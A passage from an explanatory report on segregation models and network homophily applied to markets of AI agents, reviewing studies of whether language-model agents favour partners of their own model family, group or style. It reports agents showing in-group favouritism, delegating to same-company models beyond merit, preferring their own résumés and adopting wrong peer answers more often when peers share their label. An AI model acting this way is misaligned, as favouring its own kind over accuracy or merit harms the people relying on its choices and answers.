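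Removing the large clusters prevents harms that require a large separate population. But the theorem places no limit on the number of small one-colour groups, so it offers no protection against harms that need only a few neighbouring agents, such as a handful of sellers keeping their prices up.

### A stronger incentive need not work faster

The theorem describes the long-run distribution but not how long the process takes to reach it. Kuchukova, Pappik and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Slow Mixing of the Kawasaki Dynamics on Bounded-Degree Graphs*, study a closely related swap process with homophily but no incentive. They show that if no agent has more than six neighbours and λ is below 1.5, the process gets close to its long-run distribution within order n² steps on any network. Above 1.5, it takes exponentially long on some networks, unless one colour greatly outnumbers the other. They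 do not show that the triangular lattice is one of the slow networks, and their results do not cover incentive sites.

Under Zhao and Randall's swap rule, a stronger incentive does not make the first moves out of an existing cluster more frequent. Suppose the lattice is already sorted when someone introduces dispersed incentives. The useful swap is between a poor red agent deep in the red half, who has no incentive site, and a rich blue agent who is on one deep in the blue half. Each has six like neighbours, so a proposed swap succeeds with probability λ^−12, or one in a trillion at λ = 10. This probability does not depend on the incentive strength, γ, which only makes poor agents slower to leave an incentive site they already have. A stronger incentive therefore helps hold the new arrangement in place once it forms. Another swap rule with the same long-run distribution could behave differently,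 for example if it took the destination into account.

### Amenities that separate agents

Spreading amenities out does not always reduce segregation. In Zhao and Randall's model, an incentive site attracts poor agents of both colours, regardless of who else uses it. In *Venues and segregation*, Silver, Byrne and Adler (2021) instead add venues that each belong to one group, such as churches or clubs, to a Schelling model with two groups of equal size on a 50 by 50 board. In most of their simulations, agents visit every venue of their own group within a fixed travel distance and never enter the other group's.

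An agent then counts the agents it met at venues along with its neighbours, and is content with its location if a large enough share of them belongs to its own group. In one example, a blue agent has 11 neighbours, of whom 4 (36%) are blue. It meets 18 other blue agents at its venue, which raises the share to 22 out of 29 (76%), so it stays in a neighbourhood it would otherwise have left.

With one red and one blue venue near the centre of the board, the area within reach of both became highly mixed, even when agents demanded that a fairly large share of their neighbours be from their own group. Agents beyond the reach of the venues still sorted into one-colour neighbourhoods. As the travel distance increased, the mixed area grew until it covered the whole board.

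Central amenities therefore promoted mixing here, whereas in Zhao and Randall's model they produced segregation. But red and blue agents lived side by side because each had a venue where it met only its own group. For a question about who deals with whom, this complete separation at the venues may matter more than the mixing of homes.

Silver and colleagues also spread the venues out, arranging several for each group in a ring. When agents demanded a large share of their own group but travelled only short distances, one-colour areas grew outwards from the venues. Areas around venues of the same group could then join up, even across squares from which agents could reach neither venue. Silver and colleagues call this "bridging" and say the resulting segregation is greater than the separate venues would produce. When agents travelled further, the areas served by red and blue venues overlapped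 and mixing returned.

Opening the venues to both groups did not reliably reduce segregation either. In further simulations, Silver and colleagues let some red agents enter blue venues. If agents were tolerant enough, the groups continued to mix. If they were less tolerant, the red visitors met so many blue agents that they became discontented and moved away. This left the remaining red agents with fewer red neighbours, so more of them left, including some who had never visited a blue venue. In some cases, the neighbourhood around a more open venue therefore became more segregated than the neighbourhood around a more exclusive one.

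## What changes when agents have no fixed place

The theorems on clusters and dispersed incentives apply to agents on a lattice, where each has six neighbours. An AI agent in an open market has no fixed place. It can message any agent whose address it has and change partners from one deal to the next. Changing only the network, while keeping the agents as simple as before, shows which results come from homophily and which come from the lattice.

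### When every agent has a link to every other

The formula for the stationary distribution does not require a lattice. *A Little Statistical Mechanics for the Graph Theorist* (Beaudin, Pangborn and colleagues, 2008) defines the count of unlike links for any network. The extreme case is the complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other, as on a message board that all agents read.

Suppose 12 agents run on family X and 8 on family Y, giving 12 × 8 = 96 unlike links. If two agents swap places, both are still linked to everyone, so there are still 96. The number of unlike links, h(σ), is therefore the same in every arrangement, so the factor λ^(−h) cancels out. Homophily makes swaps rarer but has no effect on who is where. This proof holds for any λ and any group sizes. With no homophily working against the incentives, any γ above 1 would still draw extra poor agents to the incentive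 sites.

The proof works only if group sizes are fixed. If owners can switch families, a market of n agents can move from an even split between two families, which has n²/4 links between unlike agents, to a single family, which has none. With 280 agents and a bias of 1.01, the single arrangement in which everyone uses family X is more probable than all the even splits together. Even a very weak bias can therefore produce a monoculture, whereas on a lattice this takes a strong bias.

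### Well-connected networks

Most networks have far fewer links than a complete graph, but they can still lack natural borders. In an expander, every group of up to half the agents has at least φ links to the outside per member, where φ is a positive number that stays the same as the network grows. A large random network in which every agent has ten partners almost certainly has a φ above 1. A square lattice is not an expander, because the lowest number of outside links per member falls as the board grows. Half of a 100 by 100 board contains 5,000 agents but can have as few as 100 links to the other half.

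Cannon and colleagues' definition of segregation requires a mostly red region with at most β√n links to the mostly blue remainder. If half the agents are red and the tolerance δ is 0.1, the region must contain at least 44% of all agents and leave out at least 44%. In an expander with φ = 1 and 10,000 agents, at least 4,444 links leave the region, or about 44√n. With a million agents, the minimum is about 444√n. It follows from the two definitions that, for any β, a large enough expander has no segregated arrangement, however strong homophily is. Zhao and Randall count only the links between unlike agents that leave the region, so under their definition the argument holds only if δ is also small compared with φ divided by the number of partners.

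But a network can fail this test and still be deeply divided. With 10,000 agents and ten partners each, there are 50,000 links. If 5,000 of them, or 50 × √n, join unlike agents, 90% of links are still between agents of the same colour and Coleman's index is 0.8. The √n test detects compact territories, which matter in a city, but the share of like links is more informative about who deals with whom.

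Simulations show that segregation can occur without a lattice. Fagiolo, Valente and Vriend (*Segregation in Networks*, 2007) gave agents mild preferences and let them respond to their neighbours on random, small-world and scale-free networks. Segregation reached levels similar to those on a lattice and did not vary dramatically between types of network.

The structure of the network can still matter. Bläsius, Friedrich and Krejca (2021) prove this for a simpler process in *The Flip Schelling Process on Random Geometric and Erdős–Rényi Graphs*. Each agent starts with a random colour, then all agents simultaneously adopt the majority colour among their neighbours, once. In a random geometric graph, which links agents that are close together on a surface, two linked agents share many neighbours and so tend to adopt the same colour. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, which links pairs at random, linked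 agents rarely share any neighbours, and the share of links between agents of the same colour stays near one half.

The theorem guarantees only a small rise, less than 0.3 percentage points on geometric graphs, although the rise in simulations was much larger. The theorem also covers only one step, so it does not conflict with Fagiolo and colleagues' finding that segregation develops on random networks.

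### Choosing partners instead of places

In an open market, agents choose links directly. Suppose an agent can reach everyone and picks partners at random, but each agent of its own family is λ times as likely to be picked as each agent of another family. Here λ applies to a single choice, whereas on the lattice it applied to a whole arrangement. If the agent's family makes up a share r of the market, the share of its links that stay inside the family is

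rλ / (rλ + 1 − r).

| λ | Family has 10% of the market | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 4 | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

At λ = 4, a fourfold preference for its own kind, an agent from the small family still makes 69% of its links outside the family. An agent from the large family makes 97% of its links inside, but 90% would be inside without any preference. The gap between a family's share of inside links and its market share is widest, at 33 percentage points, when the family has a third of the market. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007) report a similar pattern in human friendships, where middle-sized groups have the strongest bias relative to their numbers. They attribute this to both biased preferences and biased opportunities to meet.

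The formula also shows a limitation of Coleman's index, which can be the same for families with different strengths of preference. In the earlier example of a market with 20 agents, a family with 12 members and one with 3 both had an index of 0.5. Solving the formula for λ gives 2.7 for the larger family and 10.5 for the smaller one, a roughly fourfold difference in preference.

When agents choose their partners freely, separation grows gradually with λ, whereas on the triangular lattice large clusters appear once λ passes about 1.73. With two equal families, raising λ from 1.7 to 1.8 increases the share of links within families only from 63% to 64%, whatever the size of the market. Even at λ = 4, an agent that picks ten partners has two outside its family on average, and only about 11% of such agents have none. Information, offers and prices would still pass easily between the families.

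The formula is exact if agents choose independently, can reach everyone and always use the same weights. Real agents might violate these conditions in several ways.

### What can make the split sharp again

**A limit on the number of partners** is the simplest. Without a limit, an agent can add partners from its own family and keep all the others. With a limit, each new partner replaces an old one. The limit alone leaves the formula unchanged, because the formula concerns shares. But it can produce a threshold if agents also prefer tightly knit groups.

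Avetisov, Gorsky and colleagues (2018), in *Phase transitions in social networks inspired by the Schelling model*, fix each agent's number of links and favour triangles, in which three agents of the same colour are all linked to one another. When this preference exceeds a critical strength, the network splits into weakly connected clusters. A likely reason is that a link inside a dense group completes far more triangles than a link elsewhere. For example, an agent with ten same-colour partners who are all linked to one another belongs to 45 triangles.

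The number of traits that guide the choice matters too. *Structural transition in social networks* models agents with several traits, where links form depending on how many traits two agents share. Its network divides into separate communities when there are few traits, but not when there are more than a critical number. Agents that looked only at model family would be at the low end of this range.

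**Introductions through shared partners** can create a threshold even when agents have no preference for triangles. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) models two groups whose members keep replacing their links. At each step, one agent meets a candidate, either at random or through a shared partner. The agent accepts with probability s if the candidate is from its own group and 1 − s otherwise. Whenever it accepts, it drops an old link at random. The ratio s/(1 − s) corresponds to λ. If all meetings are random, the model gives the link-choice formula.

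If all meetings are introductions, the result is very different. Suppose that two equal groups are nearly separate, and only 1% of links cross between them. A partner's partner belongs to the other group if either of the two steps crosses over, so about 2% of candidates are outsiders. The preference then reduces this share by a factor of about λ. If λ is above 2, fewer than 1% of new links cross, and the remaining contact dwindles to nothing. Asikainen and colleagues' equations put the threshold at the same value, and they give the following shares of links inside the group:

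| λ | Random meetings only | Introductions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 63% |
| 1.9 | 66% | 81% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |

Random meetings prevent complete separation. At λ = 4, the same equations give 97% if nine in ten meetings are introductions and 88% if half are. These are mean-field results, so they follow averages and ignore chance fluctuations. They are not theorems about finite networks, but they closely matched simulations with 100,000 agents.

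Introductions also make it harder to infer a preference from a network. Asikainen and colleagues applied their model to 1,224 American political blogs, which linked overwhelmingly to blogs on their own side. This pattern would imply a λ of about 10 if bloggers had found each other at random, but only about 2 if they had found each other solely through existing links.

Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) appear to contradict this in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*. They prove that in a large random network with homophily, adding a link between two randomly chosen agents who share a partner makes the network more integrated on average. If two groups are equal in size and 80% of links are within groups, a partner's partner is an outsider 32% of the time. A new link made this way is therefore more likely to cross between groups than an existing link, which crosses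 20% of the time. A link between two agents picked at random would integrate the network more, because it would cross 50% of the time.

The two results differ because Abebe and colleagues let every introduction succeed. If agents apply a fourfold preference for their own family to the same candidates, only about 11% of the new links connect different families, fewer than before. Introductions therefore reduce separation when agents accept them without regard to family, and can increase it when agents prefer their own. But in the simulations in *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, introductions with a homophilic bias had no effect on segregation, while neutral ones again moderated it.

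People often meet through shared contacts and settings. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, followed a large university community and found that both strongly limited whom people could choose. A directory that suggests partners of existing partners could limit AI agents' choices in the same way.

**Cutting links after disagreement** can separate groups even if agents never seek out their own kind. In *Emergence of segregation in evolving social networks*, Henry, Prałat and Zhang (2011) place agents at random points on a scale. At each step, the process picks a link and cuts it with probability p times the distance between the two agents. If the link is cut, one of them gets a new link to a random agent.

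Henry and colleagues prove that the final distribution of distances does not depend on the initial network or on p, the strength of the aversion. A weaker aversion only makes the network take longer to reach that distribution. With four categories of distance, a random network starts with 25% of its links in each. It ends with 48% in the shortest category and 24%, 16% and 12% in the successively longer ones.

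When traits are spread evenly along the scale, everyone ends up with similar partners, but the network forms a continuous chain rather than separate clusters. Henry and colleagues obtained two visible groups in an illustration with 100 agents whose traits were concentrated near the two ends of the scale. Model family is also a trait that is divided rather than evenly spread.

For two equal families, the share of links inside families depends on the ratio of the rates at which agents cut the two kinds of link, not on the strength of the aversion. If agents cut links between families four times as often as links within them, links within a family last four times as long, and 80% of links end up inside families, as in the link-choice formula with λ = 4. This is true whether the two rates are 4% and 1% per round or 0.4% and 0.1%. However, if agents never cut links within a family, even the slightest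 aversion eventually removes every link between families. With a 1% chance of cutting each between-family link per round, the number of these links halves about every 140 rounds. Ordinary turnover among same-family partners therefore protects against complete separation.

Agents can cut different links depending on what they know about one another. *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members* reports a human experiment on political groups. Networks became more clustered in all four conditions but more segregated in only some, so clusters can form along lines other than group membership. Participants' tendency to propose links to their own side was weakest when reputations showed separately how a person had treated each side.

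If agents can change the trait itself, the outcome may reverse. *Homophily, influence and the decay of segregation in self-organizing networks* reports a proof that in large networks, even slight influence between partners overcomes the segregation that homophily would otherwise produce. The result could apply to writing style or opinions, but not to a fixed trait such as model family.

### Weak influences scattered at random

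On the lattice, dispersed incentives must outweigh homophily. But in some physical systems, arbitrarily weak, randomly scattered influences break up large one-colour domains. The physicists Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma explained why in 1975.

They considered an Ising model with a random field, in which each site slightly favours one of the two colours, independently of the other sites. Suppose everything is red, and consider turning a block of side L blue. There are two effects to compare:

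- **The gain from the field.** A block of 100 by 100 contains 10,000 sites. About half favour blue, but by chance one colour typically has an advantage of around √10,000, or 100 sites. Somewhere on a large lattice there will be blocks where the advantage is blue's.
- **The cost of the boundary.** Turning the block blue creates a boundary of 400 unlike links.

For a block of side L in d dimensions, the gain grows as L^(d/2) and the loss from broken links as L^(d−1). In three dimensions, a block of side 100 gains about 1,000 times the strength of the field but breaks 60,000 links, and the disadvantage increases with size. Weak random fields therefore leave large domains intact. In two dimensions, the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to L, so the outcome depends on the roughness of the boundary. *Random Field Ising Model*, an overview, explains that a boundary can bend to take in favourable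 sites and avoid unfavourable ones, and that this extra gain is enough to break up sufficiently large domains.

This argument is heuristic, and physicists disputed it for years. A rival method predicted that random fields would destroy order in three dimensions too. Experiments seemed to support both sides, because three-dimensional samples showed no long-range order when cooled in a magnetic field but did when cooled without one.

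Mathematicians have since proved that Imry and Ma were right about two and three dimensions. Ding and Zhuang (2021), in *Long range order for random field Ising and Potts models*, give a simpler proof for three dimensions and above. It extends the Peierls argument by reversing the field along with the colours inside a boundary. The field's direct contribution then cancels, and the length of the boundary bounds the remaining effect. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The stability of long-range order in disordered systems*, extend the method to a broad class of models. In all these results, domains survive only if the field is weak and the temperature is low. Strong random fields destroy them in any number of dimensions.

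Even in two dimensions, weak fields break up only enormous domains. Ding and Zhuang show that at low temperature, the distance over which order persists grows roughly as e^(ε^(−4/3)), where ε is the field strength. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, halving the field strength would increase a distance of 1,000 sites to about 36 million. A market with a few hundred agents would be far too small for such a weak field to matter.

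Random fields also work better when they are less scattered. *Methods for detecting Order-by-Disorder transitions* (2020) applies the Imry–Ma argument to a field that varies randomly between columns but is constant along each one. In a 100 by 100 block, the typical advantage is 10 columns of 100 sites, or 1,000 sites instead of 100, while the boundary still has 400 links. This agrees with the chessboard model, where larger cells require a weaker field.

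### Why random fields are not dispersed incentives

A random field favours a colour directly, whereas Zhao and Randall's incentive sites affect colour only through its correlation with poverty. In the Imry–Ma argument, sites can also change colour, instead of agents swapping places.

The two results also differ in how their quantities grow with size, and neither implies the other. A block benefits from a random field only through a chance imbalance, which grows as the square root of the number of sites. With evenly spaced incentive sites, the shortfall of a sorted population and the colour boundaries created by filling every site both grow in proportion to the number of agents. The comparison then depends only on the strength of the incentive relative to that of homophily, not on the size of the population.

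Extending the Imry–Ma argument to densely linked networks is an inference. A group of m agents still gains about √m times the strength of a random field by following it. The group's boundary has about √m unlike links in two dimensions and m^(2/3) in three, but at least φm in an expander. In an expander with φ = 1, a group of 10,000 agents would gain about 100 times the field's strength but create at least 10,000 unlike links. Weak random influences should therefore be even less effective than in three dimensions.

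*Random field Ising model* (2011), a study of low-energy excitations, supports the same conclusion. It finds that long-range links raise the energy needed to form boundaries, so order can persist under weak random fields in fewer dimensions than it otherwise could. If agents in a densely linked market had settled on one family, small discounts offered at random for using others would probably not make them switch.

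When agents keep their family but choose their partners, there are no sites where incentives can be placed. The nearest equivalent is a bonus for choosing partners with a second trait, such as access to a particular tool. Suppose two families are equal in size, λ is 4, and 20% of family X and 80% of family Y have the tool. A bonus that makes every partner with the tool ten times as likely to be chosen lowers the share of X's links that stay within the family from 80% to 58%. But it raises Y's share from 80% to 92%, because Y's agents also favor partners with the tool, and most of those partners are in Y.

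If both families had the tool equally often, the bonus would change neither share. This calculation extends the link-choice formula and is not a theorem about markets. Zhao and Randall's condition that the second trait must be correlated with colour still applies, but spreading the bonus evenly over all agents is no longer enough to draw both families outwards. The bonus would have to reward each family for something more common in the other.

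## Do AI agents prefer agents like themselves?

Models of segregation assume that agents prefer their own kind. Researchers have tested whether AI agents prefer others that post similar content, share an assigned human trait, belong to the same assigned group, or run on the same model family. The worry about markets splitting into blocs concerns the preference for the same model family, which has the least evidence.

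### Similar posts

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, collected 7 million posts by about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, the social network of chatbots, between April 2023 and May 2024. They converted each agent's posts into 384 numbers that represent their average content, and measured how similar two agents were by how close their numbers were. The earlier comparison of newly followed accounts with random ones, which gave a ratio of 1.91, used this measure. Agents in the same community of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar to one another as to random agents outside that community.

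The comparison with random accounts is weak evidence of preference, because agents did not choose from random accounts. At each step, an agent picked an action from a menu that included searching posts by keyword, listing trending posts and following someone. An agent that posts about cats might search for "cats" and follow one of the accounts it finds. Even if it picks among them at random, it will follow an account similar to itself.

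### Assigned human traits

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving the agent a fixed list of candidates. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku to play a new member of a growing social network. The prompt gave the new member one trait, such as "liberal" or "conservative", and listed 50 randomly chosen members with their trait and number of connections. The model chose three of them, and this repeated until the network had 350 members. Together, the four models made over a million decisions.

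Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured the result with an assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if links ignore the trait and 1 if every link joins members who share it. For two groups of equal size, it equals Coleman's index. GPT-4o Mini came close to 1 on almost every trait. This is a very strong preference, since a coefficient of 0.6 would correspond to λ = 4 in the link-choice formula, and 0.95 to λ = 39. On average across the models, political orientation had the largest effect, and gender and education the smallest. Gemini had the lowest average across traits, but its effect was weak for gender and strong for politics.

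Trivial traits can also affect which agents link to each other. In *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) gave 50 agents a random hobby, favourite colour and location, with three possible values for each. Every agent saw the others' traits and could form up to five links. Assortativity, the tendency to link to similar agents, was above the random baseline of 0 for every trait and every model. Favourite colour had about as much effect as hobby, while a lucky number between 0 and 9 had much less.

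Both experiments described the task as social and told the models little about the candidates beyond their traits and, in the first, their connections, so a model trained on human writing could reproduce how people make friends. Changing the setting can reverse the preference. In a preprint with the same title, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) gave models profiles from real networks and estimated how similarity affected their choices. With profiles of Caltech students on Facebook, each standard deviation of extra similarity multiplied a candidate's odds of selection by about 1.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11 for Llama 3. With profiles from a company, where each person was a manager or a subordinate, the same increase divided the odds by about 11 for Claude and 1.4 for Llama. Subordinates' agents tended to choose managers, as people hoping to advance their careers might.

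People given the same survey made similar choices to the models in both settings. *Human nature also manifests in AI*, an article by the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that the models' individual decisions were more consistent than people's. λ reflects noise as well as preference, so it will be high if copies of a model share a slight preference for their own kind and nearly always act on it.

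### Choosing a partner for a task

An agent looking for help with a task has a reason to choose a partner unlike itself. In July 2026, Wang, Chiu and colleagues tested whether agents do so, using Claude Haiku 4.5 (*Not Birds of a Feather*, 2026). In each of 375 trials, a host agent received a task and chose one of six partners. The researchers told the host in the prompt that all six ran on the same model, had the same capability and cost, and differed only in personality. One was open to new ideas, one conscientious, one extraverted, one agreeable, one neurotic and one balanced.

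In 150 trials, the host had no assigned personality. It chose the open candidate for every creative task and the conscientious one for nearly all planning and problem-solving tasks. In the other 225 trials, the host had one of the five marked personalities, and a candidate with the same personality was always available. The host chose that candidate 11.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random choice.

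Because some personalities were far more popular than others, a better baseline than random choice is how often hosts without a personality chose each candidate. They chose the conscientious candidate 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%, and never chose the extraverted or agreeable ones. If hosts with a personality had chosen the same way, they would have picked their own kind in (68.7 + 22.0 + 9.3 + 0 + 0)/5 = 20% of trials. The actual 11.1% is therefore further below the baseline than it first appears.

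Conscientious hosts account for most of the gap. They chose their own kind only 28.9% of the time, often explaining that another candidate would bring vigilance or ideas they lacked. The same reasoning could lead an agent to pick a partner from another model family, for example to catch errors its own family tends to make. Wang and colleagues could not test this because every agent ran on the same model.

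### Popularity can look like homophily

Agents also tend to link to others that already have many links, which network scientists call preferential attachment. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed four models only how many connections each candidate had, all four mostly chose the best-connected candidates. If the best-connected agents belong to one family, that family will have many internal links even if no agent considers family when choosing links.

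*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports model families gaining prominence in this way. Its networks had 100 agents of two types, which differed in model family, size or assigned role. The agents answered questions by pooling partial evidence or by debating. Each agent that received a message decided how much further communication and reasoning effort to devote to the connection with the sender. Larger models and some families became more central. With certain role prompts, weaker models became central instead, and the network then spread more false information.

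Part of this effect was built into the experiment. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's procedure presented agents as possible connections more often if their type was already prominent, on the grounds that real agents can't see a whole network. Prominent types would therefore have become somewhat more prominent even if agents had judged every message equally. A directory that lists popular agents first could have the same effect in a market.

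Researchers need to look at both families to distinguish homophily from popularity. Suppose families X and Y are equal in size, and agents in both are three times as likely to choose an agent from X as one from Y. Then 75% of the links that X's agents choose stay inside X, which looks like strong homophily, but only 25% of the links that Y's agents choose stay inside Y. Homophily would raise both shares above 50%.

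When both effects are present, a short calculation can separate them. Let each family's odds be the number of links its agents choose inside the family divided by the number they choose outside. For two families of equal size,

λ = √(odds of X × odds of Y),

because any extra popularity of X multiplies the first odds and divides the second by the same amount. In the example, the odds are 3 and 1/3, so λ is 1 and there is no homophily.

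In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results for gender, averaged over the four models, about 25% of all links went from a new male member to a male, and about 45% from a new female member to a female. If half the new members were of each gender, as their neutral baseline implies, men made about half their links with men, and women made about 90% of theirs with women. The odds of a same-gender link are then 1 for men and 9 for women, so λ is 3. The men's links alone would suggest no homophily, and the women's alone would suggest a ninefold preference. Together, they fit a threefold preference for one's own gender combined with a threefold preference for women among all members.

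Homophily and popularity can also reinforce each other. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) notes that in human social networks, homophily, unequal group sizes and preferential attachment can together keep a group out of the best-connected positions.

### Assigned groups

Model family could also matter as a label that divides agents into "us" and "them". Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models for the same bias. Eight agents played ten rounds in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made further choices with or without the group names and the record of earlier rounds. Chen measured favouritism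 as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other.

With no record of earlier rounds, names alone had a large effect when giving was free. The median effect was about 6 points among the 12 models that showed a clear effect. The median fell to about 2 points when agents could keep points for themselves. Tests where giving is free may therefore exaggerate how much a label would matter in trade, where choosing a worse partner costs money.

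Models' stated preferences can be just as misleading. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), most models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but tended to choose the algorithm when the choice had stakes.

In Chen's experiment, past behaviour mattered more than group names once giving had a cost. Seeing the record of past behaviour added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect extended to newcomers who had a group name but had never interacted with anyone. To find out why, Chen replaced the real record with scripted ones. The table shows average favouritism in points, except in the third column, which shows how much a real record added.

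| Model | Names only, giving is free | Names only, giving has a cost | Added by a real record, giving has a cost | Script: each group favours itself | Script: own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
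| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

When the script showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, every model also favoured the other group. When it showed everyone dividing points equally, favouritism almost disappeared. Chen concludes that agents copy the behaviour they have observed in their group and have no fixed loyalty to that group.

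Reputation could override this copying. In another script, the groups favoured their own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 divided points almost equally in live play, so favouritism might never start in a market made up only of such agents. But Astra and Sonnet copied favouritism when they were shown scripted examples of it, while Opus largely declined to copy favouritism towards its own group. A few biased agents, or a biased default in the software that connects agents, might therefore be enough to start it.

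The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording, especially in smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of the record on GPT-4.1 Mini, but nine stronger models showed the effect under every wording. Chen measured gifts of points and did not let agents choose whom to deal with, so the results do not translate directly into a λ for partner choice.

### The same model family

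*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), the most direct experiment on family labels, tested whether 12 open-weight models would agree with peers who were wrong. The questions came from nine sets, covering line lengths, factual knowledge and logical deduction. Each model saw seven supposed peers give the same wrong answer, and Soffer and colleagues counted how often it dropped the answer it had given alone and adopted theirs.

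Models gave in to their peers 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, and 16.4% of the time when labels said the peers belonged to the model's own family. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.0864), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. However, 10 of the 12 models gave in more often with the own-family label, and the result fell short of significance because of one outlier, Llama-3.2-3B. It gave in 40.8% of the time without labels and less often under every label. Without that model, the average rise was 4.4 percentage points and statistically significant (p = 0.0017).

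Labeling the peers as GPT models had a larger effect. None of the 12 models belonged to the GPT family, and with this label they adopted the wrong answer only 6.9% of the time, a significant drop. Because GPT was the only other family used, the drop could partly reflect a bias against GPT in particular.

Model family does not seem to have a special effect, though. When Soffer and colleagues instead assigned models to arbitrary blue and green groups, agreement was 16.4% with a model's own group and 4.2% with the other. Family labels produced the same agreement with a model's own side as the colours did, and less resistance to the other side. The effects of family were also no longer statistically significant when models reasoned step by step before answering.

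Agreeing with agents is also different from choosing to work with them. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing partner choice. It studied delegation among 11 models from seven companies, where a model working on a task could pass parts of it to any of the others by name. Gao and colleagues compared the share of delegations that went to a model from the same company with the share expected from the mix of available models.

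GPT-5.5 delegated to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected, though this figure is based on only 52 delegations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash each delegated to other models from their own developer about 1.5 times as often as expected. Anthropic's models showed no clear preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models only 0.70 times as often as expected.

To translate these ratios into λ, suppose a company supplies three of the 11 models. For each of its models, two of the ten possible partners come from the same company, so the expected share is 20%. A ratio of 1.5 raises the share to 30%, which corresponds to λ = 1.7, and a ratio of 3.65 raises it to 73%, which corresponds to λ = 11.

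These values would measure homophily only if the candidates were otherwise equal, but Gao and colleagues' baseline does not adjust for quality or popularity. If models from every company often delegated to OpenAI's models, that general popularity could explain part of GPT-5.5's high ratio. A fairer baseline would be how often other companies' models chose the same candidates, similar to the comparison with hosts without a personality in Wang and colleagues' study.

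When the models in Gao and colleagues' study saw only the names of the other models, they chose the one with the best record on the relevant skill in 14.2% of delegations. This rose to 29.5% when they could look up performance profiles. Agents that now choose by name might therefore choose differently if they could easily check which agents are good at which skills.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had models choose between résumés written by different models, without family labels. GPT-4o was 45% more likely to select its own résumés than Llama 3.3's, but 39% more likely to select DeepSeek-V3's than its own. Llama also selected DeepSeek's résumés slightly more often than its own. These results look more like a shared preference for DeepSeek's résumés than a general preference for one's own. However, DeepSeek still favoured its own résumés by 12% to 15.5% on a measure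 that accounted for human judgements of quality.

Agents in a market could respond to a message's style in the same way, without knowing which model wrote it. But a résumé is a finished text, and choosing one does not commit a model to dealing with its writer.

### From similar content to the same family

The studies of posts, traits and arbitrary groups show that language models can sort by almost any visible characteristic. The studies make it plausible that agents prefer their own model family, but they give no reliable estimate of how strong that preference is. It varies between models and reverses in some settings. An agent can also respond to another agent's model family only if it can see or infer it.

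A preference for similar content could still separate families indirectly if families write differently. Suppose families X and Y are equal in size, and 80% of X's agents write tersely while 80% of Y's write at length. Agents ignore family when choosing partners, but are four times as likely to choose someone who shares their style as someone who doesn't. Then 80% of links join agents with the same style, but only 61% join agents of the same family, which makes links within a family about 1.55 times as common as links between families. Even if 95% of each family's agents shared its typical style, only 74% of links would stay inside the family.

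Assigned personas could have the opposite effect. Owners can give the same persona to agents from any family, so a Qwen agent and a Gemma agent might both play a conservative investor. If agents chose partners by persona, they would form links across families. Strong homophily by persona is therefore no evidence that a market would split by model, and it could even help prevent such a split.

Wang and colleagues' design could test family preference directly if the candidates differed only in their stated model family. Hosts from every family would choose from the same list, and a bad choice would carry a penalty. Hosts whose own family was not on the list would provide a baseline for how popular each listed family is. Repeating the test with false family labels would show whether agents respond to the label or to the way another model writes.

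## Do mixed groups of AI agents split along model lines?

An agent that favours its own model family when it chooses alone may still work with everyone in a group. To find out whether groups split by family, Del Giudice and colleagues gave shared tasks to groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents and varied only what the agents knew about one another's family. The agents ran on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Qwen families, with GLM added in groups of 25.

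### Two games and a quiz

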